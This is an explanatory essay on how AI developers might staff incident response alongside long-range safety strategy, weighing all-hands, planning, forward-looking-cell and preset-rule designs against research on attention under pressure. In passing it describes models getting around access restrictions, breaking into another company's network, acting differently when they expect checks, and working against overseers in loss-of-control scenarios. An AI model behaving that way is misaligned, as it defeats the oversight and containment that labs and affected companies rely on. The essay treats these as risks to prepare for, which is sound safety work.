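# Incident response and long-range safety strategy at AI developers

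## The question, and four ways to organise a response

A frontier AI developer, or "lab", is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Its safety work falls into two parts. Incident response means detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from incidents. Long-range safety strategy deals with risks months or years ahead, through decisions about what to train, what to release and which safeguards to build. Both need people who understand the models well, and such people are scarce. During a serious incident, they tend to work on the response, and long-range questions may be neglected until it ends.

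A lab could accept that. It could instead set up a separate team to look ahead during the incident, assign someone on the response team to do so, or protect the long-range work in some other way. A regulator faces the same choice for its own staff, and could also require labs to adopt a particular arrangement.

### What counts as an acute incident

An acute incident is an event that is causing harm, or may soon do so, and needs decisions within hours or days. In a case of misuse, somebody uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into a company's computers. A capability surprise is the discovery that a model can do something dangerous that its developer had not expected. A model can also act outside its limits, for example by getting around a restriction on which systems it may reach. Several acute incidents occurred in 2026, including one in July that involved Hugging Face, a platform for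 sharing AI models.

Loss of control is the most severe kind of incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its most drastic responses include shutting down power supplies. Most incidents at a lab are far smaller, and the response may be to ban some accounts or stop a test.

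The standard definition of an incident in computer security covers only some of the events an AI developer may have to respond to. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition from federal law. It defines an incident as an event that unlawfully jeopardises information or an information system, or that breaks, or is about to break, the law or a security policy. That includes a criminal using a model to steal data, or a model entering a system it has no right to enter, but it may not include a capability surprise. Suppose a lab's own testers find that an unreleased model can write working attack code. Nobody has broken into any system and every service is running, but the lab still has to decide quickly who keeps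 access to the model and whether its release goes ahead. The release decision is also a matter of long-range strategy, so response and strategy overlap from the first hour.

### Hours against months

Guides to incident response differ in their wording but largely agree on the order of events. Somebody notices a sign of trouble and checks that it is real. Responders contain the problem, remove its cause and restore normal service. The organisation then works out what to change and uses this to prepare for the next incident. Gruetzemacher's stages are detection, verification, response and recovery, with the response split into containment and "threat neutralization". The split matters because responders who relax containment before they have removed the threat have to start again. The decision to restore service may therefore be one of the most consequential in an emergency, even though it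 can look like the end of one.

AI companies have their own tools for containment. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists isolating the servers that run a model, revoking customers' access, freezing fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model), restricting what AI agents may do, and going back to an earlier version known to be safe. Some of these steps already appear in labs' safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which safeguards each capability or risk triggers. The framework of Nvidia, a chip maker that also develops models, provides for regular safety drills and for reducing access to a misused model, rolling it back or withdrawing it (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

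A lab may need to take such steps within hours. Decisions about training and safeguards play out over months, so how much an incident disrupts them depends a good deal on how long the response lasts. According to Nelson and colleagues, incidents were fairly rare and narrow when NIST issued the previous version of its guide in 2012, and a separate team could usually finish the response and recovery within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. A strategy team loses very little if it sets aside its other work for two days, but if it does so for two months, it may miss the decision on the next model.

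NIST recommends handling longer incidents by spreading the response across the whole organisation and sharing lessons as soon as responders learn them. An incident may be the best evidence a lab's strategists get all year about how its models behave in the world, which is a reason to keep them close to it. But a response that draws on the whole organisation for months can also take up all their time.

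### The Incident Command System

The usual vocabulary for organising a response comes from the Incident Command System (ICS), the standard American structure for emergencies. According to the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023), it began in the 1970s, when local, state and federal agencies built a shared system for firefighting in California. In 1982 they began adapting it to every kind of emergency. Governments, charities and private companies now use it.

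One person, the incident commander, has authority over the response, though when several agencies share responsibility, their representatives can hold the post jointly. Up to four sections report to the commander. The operations section does the hands-on work, such as putting out a fire. The planning section tracks the situation and writes the plan. The logistics section finds the equipment, food, transport and buildings that responders need, and the finance and administration section keeps track of hours, contracts and costs.

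The commander opens a section only when the incident is large enough to need one, and does any job that nobody else has taken on. FEMA's manual gives the example of planning, which the commander must do personally unless they delegate it. In a small or hurried response, the person responsible for looking ahead is therefore also the one with the most immediate work.

Work proceeds in cycles called operational periods. Each has its own plan and usually lasts 12 to 24 hours, according to FEMA's glossary. The commander sets objectives, the planning section turns them into an incident action plan with contributions from the other sections, and the operations section carries it out. The results inform the next period's objectives.

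Everyone in the structure has one boss. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristics*, a lesson from a course on the national system that includes ICS, calls this unity of command. The principle is meant to stop people from receiving conflicting instructions. The lesson also suggests that each supervisor have about five subordinates, and it tells responders not to turn up unless someone with authority has asked for them, because uninvited help can overburden the commander.

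In a public agency, an administrator above the commander sets the overall direction, and the commander works out detailed objectives from it. At a lab, the administrator's nearest equivalent would be the chief executive or the board. A team that wants to influence a response without being part of it can advise at that level.

### The four designs

A lab can organise its people in four basic ways during an acute incident. These arrangements differ in who thinks about later consequences while the incident is under way, and in whom those people answer to.

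| Design | Who looks ahead during the incident | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All hands | Nobody in particular: everyone joins the response and strategy waits | The incident commander, like everyone else |
| 2. Planning inside the response | A planning function within the response | The incident commander |
| 3. Forward-looking cell | A small separate team with no part in containment | The top decision-maker |
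| 4. Standing strategy team with preset rules | The usual strategy staff, who stay out of the response while rules fixed in advance say when to pause or escalate | Their usual managers |

**All hands.** The best argument for putting everyone on the incident is that people with the right skills are scarce. Gekker and colleagues point out that analysing AI security problems may take knowledge of both machine learning and cybersecurity, and that few people have both. If only a handful of employees can work out what a misbehaving model is doing, holding one of them back could prolong the harm. Ending the incident quickly may also be the fastest way to get everyone back to long-range work, and they will return knowing more.

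Adding people does not always speed up a response. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter on handling software failures, describes a fictional incident in which a well-meaning engineer makes a change without consulting the colleague in charge and crashes the servers that were still running. FEMA's rule about uninvited help guards against the same problem. A sensible all-hands response would make everyone available to the commander but let only a few people change the system.

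**Planning inside the response.** Planners who work for the commander see the same reports the commander does, and what they write goes into the plan that everybody follows. If they realise that tonight's fix will destroy evidence the lab needs next month, they can get the fix changed. ICS supports this kind of planning. FEMA's *Incident Command System* (2008) makes the planning section responsible for information on the "current and forecasted situation". In FEMA's training on crisis planning, plans for particular problems, such as interim housing or restoring power, can cover several operational periods.

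It is less certain how far ahead such planners look in practice. Google adapted ICS for its own outages, and its chapter assigns "longer-term issues" to the planning role, such as filing bug reports, ordering dinner, arranging handovers and tracking temporary changes so that someone can undo them later. The main roles in Google's *Incident Management Guide* are a commander, a communications lead and an operations lead, with no planning lead. A lab that borrowed this structure unchanged could end up with a planning function that looks no further ahead than the next morning. The lab could write a longer horizon into the job, but the planner would still work for a commander whose first task is to end the incident.

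**A forward-looking cell.** This design gives a few people direct access to the chief executive and no containment duties, because those handling an incident have limited attention for anything else. In Google's story, the engineer on call is so absorbed in the technical fault that she cannot think about the wider problem. When Google retells the story with good management, a colleague takes command and leaves her to the repair. A forward-looking cell would relieve the commander in the same way, on the assumption that the commander is absorbed too. According to the theory of threat rigidity, threatened organisations also take in less information, centralise control and fall back on habit. If this affects the whole response, planners inside it may be affected too, and a separate cell would be better placed to ask whether the company is working on the right problem.

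The idea already exists in crisis management, where it is called a Rapid Reflection Force. *Force de reflexion rapide projetable* (2025), a French paper, cites a 2005 manifesto by Arjen Boin and Patrick Lagadec, along with articles from 2007 and 2008 in which Lagadec, Pierre Béroux and Xavier Guilhou discuss putting such teams to work. The cell is likely to take people who are also wanted for the response. It also complicates command. Each person still has one boss, but the chief executive now hears from two groups, and the commander may have the objectives changed halfway through an operational period on the advice of people who are not doing the work.

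**A standing strategy team can work from preset rules.** Some decisions are easier to make well when nobody is under pressure. A lab might decide in advance that if a model under test reaches an outside system, all similar tests stop until a named executive approves a restart. Nobody then has to think of stopping the tests during the incident, and the strategy staff can carry on with their ordinary work.

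Gruetzemacher's plan for loss of control uses preset rules for accidents but not for an AI that deliberately works against its overseers. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic measures set up beforehand, like a trading halt on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a reactor. They suit accidents because the trouble ends once something breaks the link between the systems. An AI that works against its overseers will adapt to whatever they do, so in that case Gruetzemacher wants people to authorise each escalation. The proposal concerns catastrophes that reach well beyond one company, but the same reasoning applies to a lab. Preset rules should work best where the trigger is easy to observe and the action is easy to reverse. They are weakest against a capability surprise, because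 the developer did not expect it, although a general rule such as "stop and call the chief executive" could still apply. The strategists also need regular updates on the incident, or they may spend weeks on a plan that it has already made obsolete.

A lab can combine these four designs, except that a strict all-hands response rules out the other three while it lasts. For example, the lab could put everyone on the incident for the first day, and a preset rule could then release two or three members of the standing strategy team to form a cell. Meanwhile, the planning section would keep preparing for the next operational period.

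Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of these designs in an AI company. Gekker and colleagues write that existing models of incident response do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI. They recommend projects including tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined incident, and empirical studies of response playbooks before companies adopt them widely. A fair test would be difficult even for a willing lab. Serious incidents are few and differ from one another. A company can see within days how quickly it contained an incident, but a poor decision about what to train next might take a year to show, and by then it would be hard to trace back to how the company had organised its response.

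## Why pressure narrows attention, and what a second team costs

Without a direct test in an AI company, the case for a forward-looking cell has to start from theory. Psychologists, economists and organisational researchers have explained in several ways why capable people overlook important things in an emergency. Their explanations differ on the cause, and so on what would help.

### Attention under stress

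The oldest explanation for why pressure narrows attention is that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person or animal uses. *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (Easterbrook, 1959) drew this principle from about 60 earlier studies, whose subjects ranged from hungry rats to typists and telegraph operators. Total capacity stays the same, but more of it goes to the central task. Performance on that task improves, while performance on anything that depends on peripheral cues gets worse. People call this tunnel vision, though *Cognitive tunneling* (1983) treats it as a narrowing of attention, not eyesight.

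Suppose an engineer at a lab is tracing how a model got into another company's network. On Easterbrook's principle, the engineer will trace the route well, perhaps better than on a calm day, but may pass over a line in the log suggesting that the model behaves differently when it expects someone to check its work. That line doesn't help end the intrusion, but it could matter a lot for next year's training. If capacity is fixed, telling the engineer to keep an open mind won't help much, and following up on that line has to be someone else's main task. The principle therefore supports dividing the work, but it doesn't settle whether the second person should sit in a separate cell or at the next desk.

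### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that groups and whole organisations narrow in a similar way. Amabile and Conti (1999) describe a threat in this theory as an external event that people believe will harm their vital interests. As information comes through fewer channels and control moves up to fewer people, the organisation falls back on the response it has practised most. Staw and colleagues based the argument on existing research and collected no new data.

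Whether rigidity does harm depends on whether the practised response fits the crisis. The theory has a bad name, but Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that its originators thought rigidity could be useful. When criminals use stolen accounts to write malicious software, a lab should probably ban the accounts and warn the victims, as it always does, and central control will speed that up. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), which applies the theory to emergencies, locates the danger in crises that are new or very large. A capability surprise is new by definition. A lab that has only rehearsed security breaches may treat it as one, and look for an intruder and a vulnerability to patch when it should be asking which of its other models have the same ability.

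A separate cell offers less protection against this than it may seem to. People with no containment duties still work for the threatened company, and may be just as worried about its reputation and their jobs. The theory also predicts that the chief executive, to whom the cell reports, will make more of the decisions, using fewer sources, and the cell's memos could be among those ignored. *Reexamining threat rigidity* suggests other remedies, including crew resource management, which trains aircraft crews to share information and challenge one another. A lab could give its responders that kind of training without setting up a second team.

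The theory is also less settled than its popularity suggests. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than four decades of work, found that researchers often departed from the theory's core arguments, and that it remained unclear which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. This is a practical problem for a lab, because a capability surprise may not feel like a threat. Staff who discover that a model is unexpectedly good at finding software flaws may see a potential product. Threat rigidity would then not apply, and any neglect of the long-range questions would come from enthusiasm.

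### Tunneling

A shortage of time can narrow attention even when nobody feels threatened. Harvard Gazette's *Taming the ticking mind* (2014) explains that scarcity, whether of time, money or anything else, helps people focus and can make them more inventive, but also makes them lose sight of important things that are less immediate. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir, who study scarcity, call this "tunneling".

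*Cut Your Company's Fat but Keep Some Slack*, a strategy+business article adapted from the book *Scarcity* (2013), applies the idea to companies. Overstretched executives deal with emergencies and put off structural problems, which then cause new emergencies and leave even less time. Microsoft shipped Windows 2000 late, with 28,000 known bugs, and the team went straight to work on a patch for them, which left it badly placed to deal with any new ones.

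Tunneling implies that a long incident response at a lab will lead to more incidents. By the sixth week, the lab is relying on temporary fixes that nobody has had time to replace, and one of them may cause the next emergency.

Mullainathan and Shafir's remedy is slack. In 2002 St. John's, a hospital in Missouri, had every operating room fully booked, and emergencies, about a fifth of the load, kept displacing planned surgery. An outside adviser proposed keeping one room free for emergencies. The hospital could soon take 5.1 percent more cases, and operations after 3 p.m. fell by 45 percent. Mullainathan and Shafir also advise companies to make a person or team responsible for what might disrupt the business tomorrow. They compare this role to that of chief risk officers at banks, who sit apart from the other managers and report directly to the chief executive.

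That team would look much like a forward-looking cell, except that it would be permanent. The hospital, though, is a better argument for the standing strategy team. St. John's set capacity aside for emergencies so that planned work could continue undisturbed in the other rooms. A lab could do the same by keeping enough trained responders in reserve that its strategists never had to join them. The evidence is only one before-and-after case, however, and the hospital had a steady flow of emergencies to plan for. A lab may go months without a serious incident and then need forty people at once, which makes an idle reserve much harder to justify to whoever pays for it.

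### The first explanation

In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, Weick (1988) argues that people in a crisis find out what they are facing by acting on it, and that each action also changes the situation. The first responses therefore set the course of the crisis. People who freely take a public action that is hard to undo have a reason to defend it, and that defence can harden into an assumption that nobody examines.

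Weick's main case is the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide chemical plant. Management had kept the dangerous process secret, partly to avoid "unnecessary" alarm. When gas began to escape, staff turned the warning siren off after five minutes and did not restart it until the leak had gone on for 90 minutes. Secrecy was one of the last contributors to the crisis that workers considered. Weick returned to the case in *Reflections on Enacted Sensemaking in the Bhopal Disaster* (2010) and concluded that people there had felt very little doubt and had seldom updated their hunches.

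A press statement can commit a lab to an early explanation in the same way. If the lab announces within hours that a stolen account was behind an attack, its staff will be slow to consider that the model would have given the same help to any paying customer. The lab could reduce this risk by announcing only what it has observed and explaining it later. It could also ask people who had no part in the first explanation to look for evidence against it. The need for such people is probably the best theoretical argument for a separate cell.

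### What the second team costs

Weick's theory also supplies an argument against a second team. If people come to understand a crisis by acting, a team with no part in containment will understand it less well. Weick warns that reluctance to act may lead to less understanding and more errors, and he prefers mixed teams in constant contact to specialists isolated from one another. A forward-looking team also takes people away from the response. The Bhopal plant had cut its operating staff from 12 to 6 per shift, which left fewer people to notice that something was wrong.

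Having two teams also creates other problems. The cell depends on the responders for facts, so every briefing takes time from somebody who could be working on the incident, and the cell's best questions will tend to go to the busiest people. If the lab limits briefings to protect the responders, the two teams' understanding of the incident will diverge. Say the responders learn at two o'clock that the model has reached a second company. At four, the cell may still send the chief executive a paper written on the assumption that there is only one, and the chief executive must work out which account is current before deciding anything.

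It can also become unclear who is responsible for what. A responder who notices something odd may assume that the cell is looking into it, while the cell assumes that the responders have already explained it. A shared log listing who is responsible for each open question would help, as would a rule that the cell may advise but not give orders.

The hardest drawback of a second team to avoid is that it takes experts away from the first. The second team needs people who understand the model, or its warnings will be too general to use, but those are the people the commander most wants. The shortage of experts that Gekker and colleagues describe is therefore a reason against a second team as well as a reason for putting everyone on the first.

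### Why separation needs a link at the top

Businesses face a slower version of this problem when they try to develop something new while running what they already have. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, calls the search for new possibilities "exploration" and the refinement and use of existing ones "exploitation". The two compete for the same scarce resources, and exploration tends to lose because its returns are less certain and arrive later and further from the people who did the work. Exploitation gives quick, clear feedback, so organisations get better at it, which makes it more attractive still. During an incident the imbalance is extreme, because blocking an account shows results within minutes. The parallel isn't exact, since containing an unfamiliar incident also involves a good deal of exploration.

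March explores the trade-off with a computer simulation. Reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about them, and the organisation has a "code" of official beliefs, which starts out neutral. In each round, a person who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the official belief with probability p₁, unless the code is neutral on it. The organisation also updates the code, using the beliefs of the people who are right about more facts than the code is. If k more of those people disagree with the code on a fact than agree with it, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, some of which are false.

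Across 80 runs of each version of March's model, organisational knowledge ended up highest when the code learned quickly from people who were slow to adopt it. People who adopted the code quickly benefited at first, but they left it with nobody to learn from. For a lab, this suggests a cell that is slow to accept the responders' account and a leadership that is quick to adopt the cell's findings. It also suggests a limit to briefings, which keep the cell up to date but may weaken its doubts. However, March's code always learns from people who really do know more, and ten hours into an incident neither the chief executive nor anyone else can tell who those people are.

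O’Reilly and Tushman (2004), in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, studied how 15 business units in nine industries handled the trade-off in 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. In 15 attempts, the company gave the project a separate unit with its own staff and culture but connected it to the senior management team, and more than 90 percent of these reached their goals. Four companies set up independent teams without that support, and none succeeded. Nine cross-functional teams, which worked inside the company but outside its management hierarchy, also failed to reach their goals. Of seven projects run within the ordinary structure, about a quarter succeeded. Eight projects switched to the separate but connected design partway through, and seven improved substantially.

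These are small groups, and the companies chose their own designs, so better-run companies may have chosen the better design. The projects also lasted years. Still, one of the cases shows how a link at the top can fail. In 1995 *USA Today* set up its online service on a separate floor and staffed it largely with outsiders. The head of the service sat on the publisher's executive team, but the other executives saw the service as a competitor and had little reason to help. The service ran short of cash and began losing talented staff. In 2000 the publisher put a new person in charge. The heads of the print, online and television operations began meeting every day, and executives' bonuses came to depend on the results of all three. The units stayed physically separate.

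So a forward-looking cell may need more than access to the chief executive. The incident commander also needs a reason to cooperate with it, and the two leaders need a regular time to share information. Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues (2009), in *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity*, reached a compatible result with data from 230 organisations. They examined four kinds of link between separate units and found that the benefit of separation came through two of them, cohesion among the top managers and formal connections across departments. It did not come through shared rewards for the top team, which *USA Today* relied on.

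The alternative is to have one unit do both jobs. Hill, in *Organizational Ambidexterity*, calls this "contextual" ambidexterity, while "structural" ambidexterity uses separate units. The contextual kind depends on a working culture that supports both jobs. In an incident, it means that the people responding also do the planning. This avoids most of the drawbacks of a second team, but the planners are still under pressure.

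### An invented example

A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose containing an incident takes 2,000 person-hours and the lab has 40 responders. If the work divides evenly, containment takes 50 hours. Moving four people to a cell leaves 36, who need 55.6 hours, so the harm lasts 5.6 hours longer.

Suppose the incident may contain a pattern that the responders would miss, such as a sign that the next model will have the same fault, and that missing it would do as much harm as 200 extra hours of exposure. The cell is worth running if it raises the chance of catching the pattern by more than 5.6 ÷ 200, or about 2.8 percentage points. If missing the pattern would do only as much harm as 50 extra hours, the cell would have to raise that chance by about 11 points.

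The 2.8-point threshold is harder to reach than it looks, because the pattern has to exist, the cell has to spot it when the responders would not, and the leadership has to act on the warning. If one incident in five contains a pattern that the responders would miss, the cell must spot it and persuade the leadership in about 14 percent of those incidents.

The delay depends heavily on who moves to the cell. Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 hours are analysis that only eight experts can do, while the other 32 responders do the rest alongside them. With everyone on the response, both parts take 50 hours. If four of the experts move, the analysis takes 100 hours and holds up everything else. If one expert and three others move, the delay is only slightly longer than in the simple case.

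The delay also depends on how much the last few responders contribute. Suppose that 25 of the 50 hours are spent waiting for test results or replies from other companies, and that more people would speed up only the remaining 1,000 person-hours of work. The delay then falls by half. If the response is so crowded that people get in each other's way, moving four of them might not delay it at all.

| Who moves to the cell | Containment time | Delay | Gain needed to break even |
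|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 40 interchangeable responders | 55.6 hours | 5.6 hours | 2.8 points |
| Four of the eight experts | 100 hours | 50 hours | 25 points |
| One expert and three others | 57.1 hours | 7.1 hours | 3.6 points |
| Four of 40, when half the time is waiting | 52.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.4 points |

The lab can also shorten the delay by forming the cell later. If all 40 people in the simple case work on containment for the first 25 hours and four of them then form the cell, the delay is again only 2.8 hours. But if Weick is right about first responses, waiting also has a drawback, because by then the lab has been acting on its first explanation for a whole day and may already have given it to the press.

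## Experiments on commanders and teams under pressure

A forward-looking cell justifies its staff only if responders often miss later consequences and nothing that takes fewer resources would correct this. Researchers have tested parts of both conditions on fire commanders, emergency officials, sailors and students, mostly in exercises lasting an hour or two.

### Acting without a plan

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An Investigation of Operational Decision Making in Situ*, used helmet cameras to film British fire commanders at 33 real incidents, from minor ones to serious road accidents. They coded the footage as a sequence of three activities: assessing the situation, forming a plan and carrying it out. After assessing the situation, commanders were significantly more likely to go straight to action than to form a plan, although national guidance assumed they would go through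 the activities in order. They did this even at the start of an incident, when one would expect the most planning.

The cameras could only record what commanders said and did, so they could miss an experienced commander recognising a type of fire and knowing at once how to fight it, or making a plan without mentioning it. These may not be bad at a house fire, where the commander has seen many others and has to move quickly. They are riskier in a capability surprise at a lab, because nobody there has a similar case to recognise and colleagues can't correct a plan they haven't heard.

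### Three questions before acting

In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015) randomly assigned experienced commanders to one of two kinds of training, each lasting about an hour. Both groups watched film of a car trapped in floodwater and said what they would do next each time it paused. One group followed the standard guidance, while the other learned "decision controls", three questions to ask before acting: what the action was for, what it would probably lead to, and whether the benefit justified the risk.

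The commanders then took charge of simulated incidents. In the first experiment, they wore virtual-reality goggles and dealt with a house fire, a road collision and a fire in a skip (a large waste container) that spread to a shop. The second recreated the same incidents on a training ground with real crews. For the third, the researchers set fire to a disused building and sent crews to it as if to an emergency.

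In the results table, the effect size d is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. "Anticipation" is the average number of times a commander followed an assessment of the situation with a remark about how it might develop, for example that a fire could spread next door.

| Setting | Commanders | Reduction in going straight to action (d) | Anticipation, standard and new training | Seconds to respond to a surprise, standard and new training |
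|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality, three incidents | 46 | 1.62 | 4.95 and 11.79 | 5.73 and 4.45 |
| Training ground, three incidents | 10 | 2.82 | 3.20 and 4.80 | 2.59 and 1.76 |
| Burning building, one incident | 24 | 1.87 | 0.92 and 4.92 | 1.50 and 2.67 |

In all three settings, commanders with standard training behaved much like those at real incidents, and learning the three questions made commanders less likely to skip planning. The gain in anticipation was significant in virtual reality and at the burning building, but not among the ten commanders on the training ground. Even commanders who had learned the questions usually did not look ahead aloud when they finished assessing the situation. They did so about 28 percent of the time in virtual reality, against 12 percent for the others, and about 26 percent of the time at the burning building, against about 5 percent.

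The training produced no statistically significant differences in response time. The samples were too small to rule out a delay of a second or two at the burning building, but that would hardly matter to a lab making decisions over hours.

It is much less clear that the commanders made better decisions. The training asked them to explain their thinking aloud, and the researchers then measured how much they planned aloud, so some of the change may have been in how they talked. Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that decisions or communication improved. They also tested people soon after the training, so the results don't show how much a commander would remember six months later. British emergency services adopted the questions anyway, and their joint doctrine has included them since 2016, according to Cardiff University's *Improving decision making in the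 emergency services*.

For a lab, this kind of training is the alternative to a separate cell that takes the least staff time. In the invented incident described earlier, a cell of four would use about 222 person-hours during the emergency. Training all 40 responders for an hour would use 40 person-hours, all beforehand, and would not create a second team with its own version of events. The lab could also add its own question, such as which later decision an action might affect. The questions can also be used for slower decisions. The National Fire Chiefs Council's *Decision-making*, guidance for fire control rooms, applies the same process when staff have time to form plans.

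The questions are limited because they only come up when somebody is about to act. They might stop an engineer from wiping a server whose logs the lab will need next month, but they probably wouldn't get the engineer to follow up an odd line in those logs that is irrelevant to the repair, as a cell could.

### Groups whose job is to look ahead

In Britain, a Strategic Coordinating Group of senior officials sets the overall strategy for a major emergency and leaves the hands-on work to others. Its duties include anticipating later problems and preparing for recovery. Of the people in these studies, its members have the role most like that of a lab's executives.

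*Decision making in multi-agency groups at simulated major incident emergencies* (Wilkinson, Cohen-Hatton and Honey, 2019) analysed video of 18 multi-agency groups at training events in Wales. Each group had about eight members, drawn from the emergency services, health bodies, government and other agencies. Nine groups dealt with a chemical fire at an industrial site, and nine with a crash between a passenger train and a truck carrying a hazardous substance. Beforehand, all the groups had about an hour of training that covered the official decision model, but they then gave little attention to one of its steps, identifying options and contingencies. *Understanding how groups make strategic decisions in emergencies* (Wilkinson, 2020), a thesis that also draws on a four-day exercise in London, reports that all the groups rarely considered alternatives. Cardiff University's summary adds that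 they did little horizon-scanning.

So people do not look ahead just because they are away from the front line and it is part of their job. These groups also had to decide urgently whether to evacuate residents threatened by toxic smoke. A lab's executives would be in much the same position, with regulators, customers and the press waiting for answers. If a lab wants a cell to do better, it should probably keep the cell out of every urgent decision, not only containment.

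The officials' hour of training seems to have had less effect than the fire commanders' hour. The commanders had practised three specific questions on a series of clips, while the officials' session had to cover command structures and their own role as well as the decision model. The comparison is limited because the studies measured different things and the Welsh exercises had no untrained groups, but a lab that chooses training would be wise to have people practise the questions on realistic cases.

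In a second analysis of the same videos, *Variation in exploration and exploitation in group decision-making*, Wilkinson, Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2021) found that the groups worked very differently. Some moved to action sooner, while others kept going back and forth between assessing the situation and planning. The more a group explored in this way, the more steps it took to reach the decision on evacuation. According to the thesis, 13 of the 18 groups reached a decision, and 10 of those chose to evacuate. The designers deliberately gave neither scenario a right answer, so the results can't show whether the groups that took more steps made better decisions.

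Individuals may differ in a similar way. Catherwood (2022), in *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias*, studied fire service staff in simulated incidents and suggests that some tend to accept little information and miss things, while others accept more and raise false alarms. Pressure may bring out either tendency. A lab could staff its cell with people who tend to raise false alarms, since missing something would defeat the cell's purpose, but the chief executive would then have to sort through more false warnings.

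### Threat, stress and rank

In *Group Decision Making under Threat* (1985), Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly tested threat rigidity in a business simulation called the Tycoon Game. The theory predicts that threat restricts a group's use of information and concentrates control among fewer people. The experiment found the first effect but not the second.

A U.S. Navy experiment found something close to the opposite of centralisation. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, asked 78 students at a technical school to judge which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. Each man gave an answer, saw his partner's answer and then made a final choice. The partner was an actor on videotape, introduced as either a higher-ranking lieutenant or a lower-ranking seaman. The experimenters arranged for the two to disagree on most of the 25 slides. They also told some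 students that tear gas would enter the room during the task, though none did.

Without the threat of gas, the students stuck to their own answers in 57 percent of disagreements with the lieutenant and 73 percent of those with the seaman. With the threat, they did so in 41 and about 60 percent. Under stress, people listened more to their partners, whether the partner was senior or junior to them. If executives react in the same way, they may be more open to a cell's advice in an emergency than threat rigidity would lead us to expect. The patterns had no right answer, though, and it is easier to give way on a guess than on a decision that could lose the company its biggest customer.

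The result for the lower-ranking students is more worrying, because a cell is junior to the chief executive it advises. If its members defer more readily under stress, they may drop a warning as soon as the chief executive looks doubtful. Driskell and Salas also describe an earlier flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated on the final approach to landing. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer failed to take over. A cell could guard against this kind of deference by writing down its view before it hears the chief executive's.

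In *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999) found that people under stress shifted their attention from the team towards themselves, and that teams whose members did so performed worse. Stress had much less effect on performance once they accounted for this shift. In a lab with a separate cell, responders under stress might not think to pass on a fact that matters only to the cell. In a doctoral dissertation, Ellis (2003) found that stress did less harm to how team members obtained information from one another when they had shared information beforehand. This is a reason for responders and likely cell members to work together before an incident.

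Threats to a group's self-image can also harm its decisions. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, found that groups made poor decisions when the experimenters both strengthened their sense of being a group and threatened their self-esteem. Such groups made better decisions when they had an excuse ready for doing badly. A lab incident usually threatens the reputation of the people who built the model, and they are often the ones who investigate it. Telling them early that the inquiry is not meant to assign blame is easy and might help them consider explanations that embarrass them.

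There is still little research on whole teams. *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying* (2021), a review of work outside medicine published between 2008 and 2020, found only 15 studies that met its criteria, five of which were experiments. The potential effects of stress it lists include a narrow focus on carrying out the task, unclear responsibilities and a poorer understanding of the situation.

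### Borrowing time

The argument that a busy lab will tunnel draws on experiments with a mixed replication record. In the original five, published in 2012, people played games with large or small budgets of time, shots or guesses. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir (2019), in *An exercise in self-replication*, repeated all five with far more players, between 876 and 1,439 in each analysis. Nine of the 13 original results held up, two were in the same direction but much weaker, and two did not replicate.

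The best-supported finding is that people who are short of something borrow too much of it. In a quiz game, players with little time borrowed 29 percent of their budget from later rounds, compared with 8 percent for players with plenty. In a shooting game, players with few shots scored 0.44 on a standardised scale when they could not borrow and −0.40 when they could. Being able to borrow made almost no difference to players with many shots. Consistent with the theory, scarcity also made people concentrate harder, so players with few shots aimed for longer.

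The link between concentration and borrowing did not replicate. In the original shooting game, the longer players with few shots spent aiming, the more they later borrowed (a correlation of 0.34), but in the larger replication the correlation was effectively zero (−0.007). Scarcity also did not leave players mentally tired, and those with less did slightly better on a later test of mental control. It is plausible that a hard-pressed lab will "borrow" by using temporary fixes and postponing decisions, but these experiments do not show that staff concentrating too hard would be the cause.

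The games support limiting what people can borrow, which the lab could do with a preset rule. For example, it could give every temporary fix an expiry date, or require an executive's approval before the response takes anyone off long-range work for more than a week. If concentration were the cause, the lab would instead need somebody with a wider view. The analogy is imperfect because the experimenters heavily penalized borrowing, while in a real incident, taking a strategist away for two days may be well worth the delay to other work.

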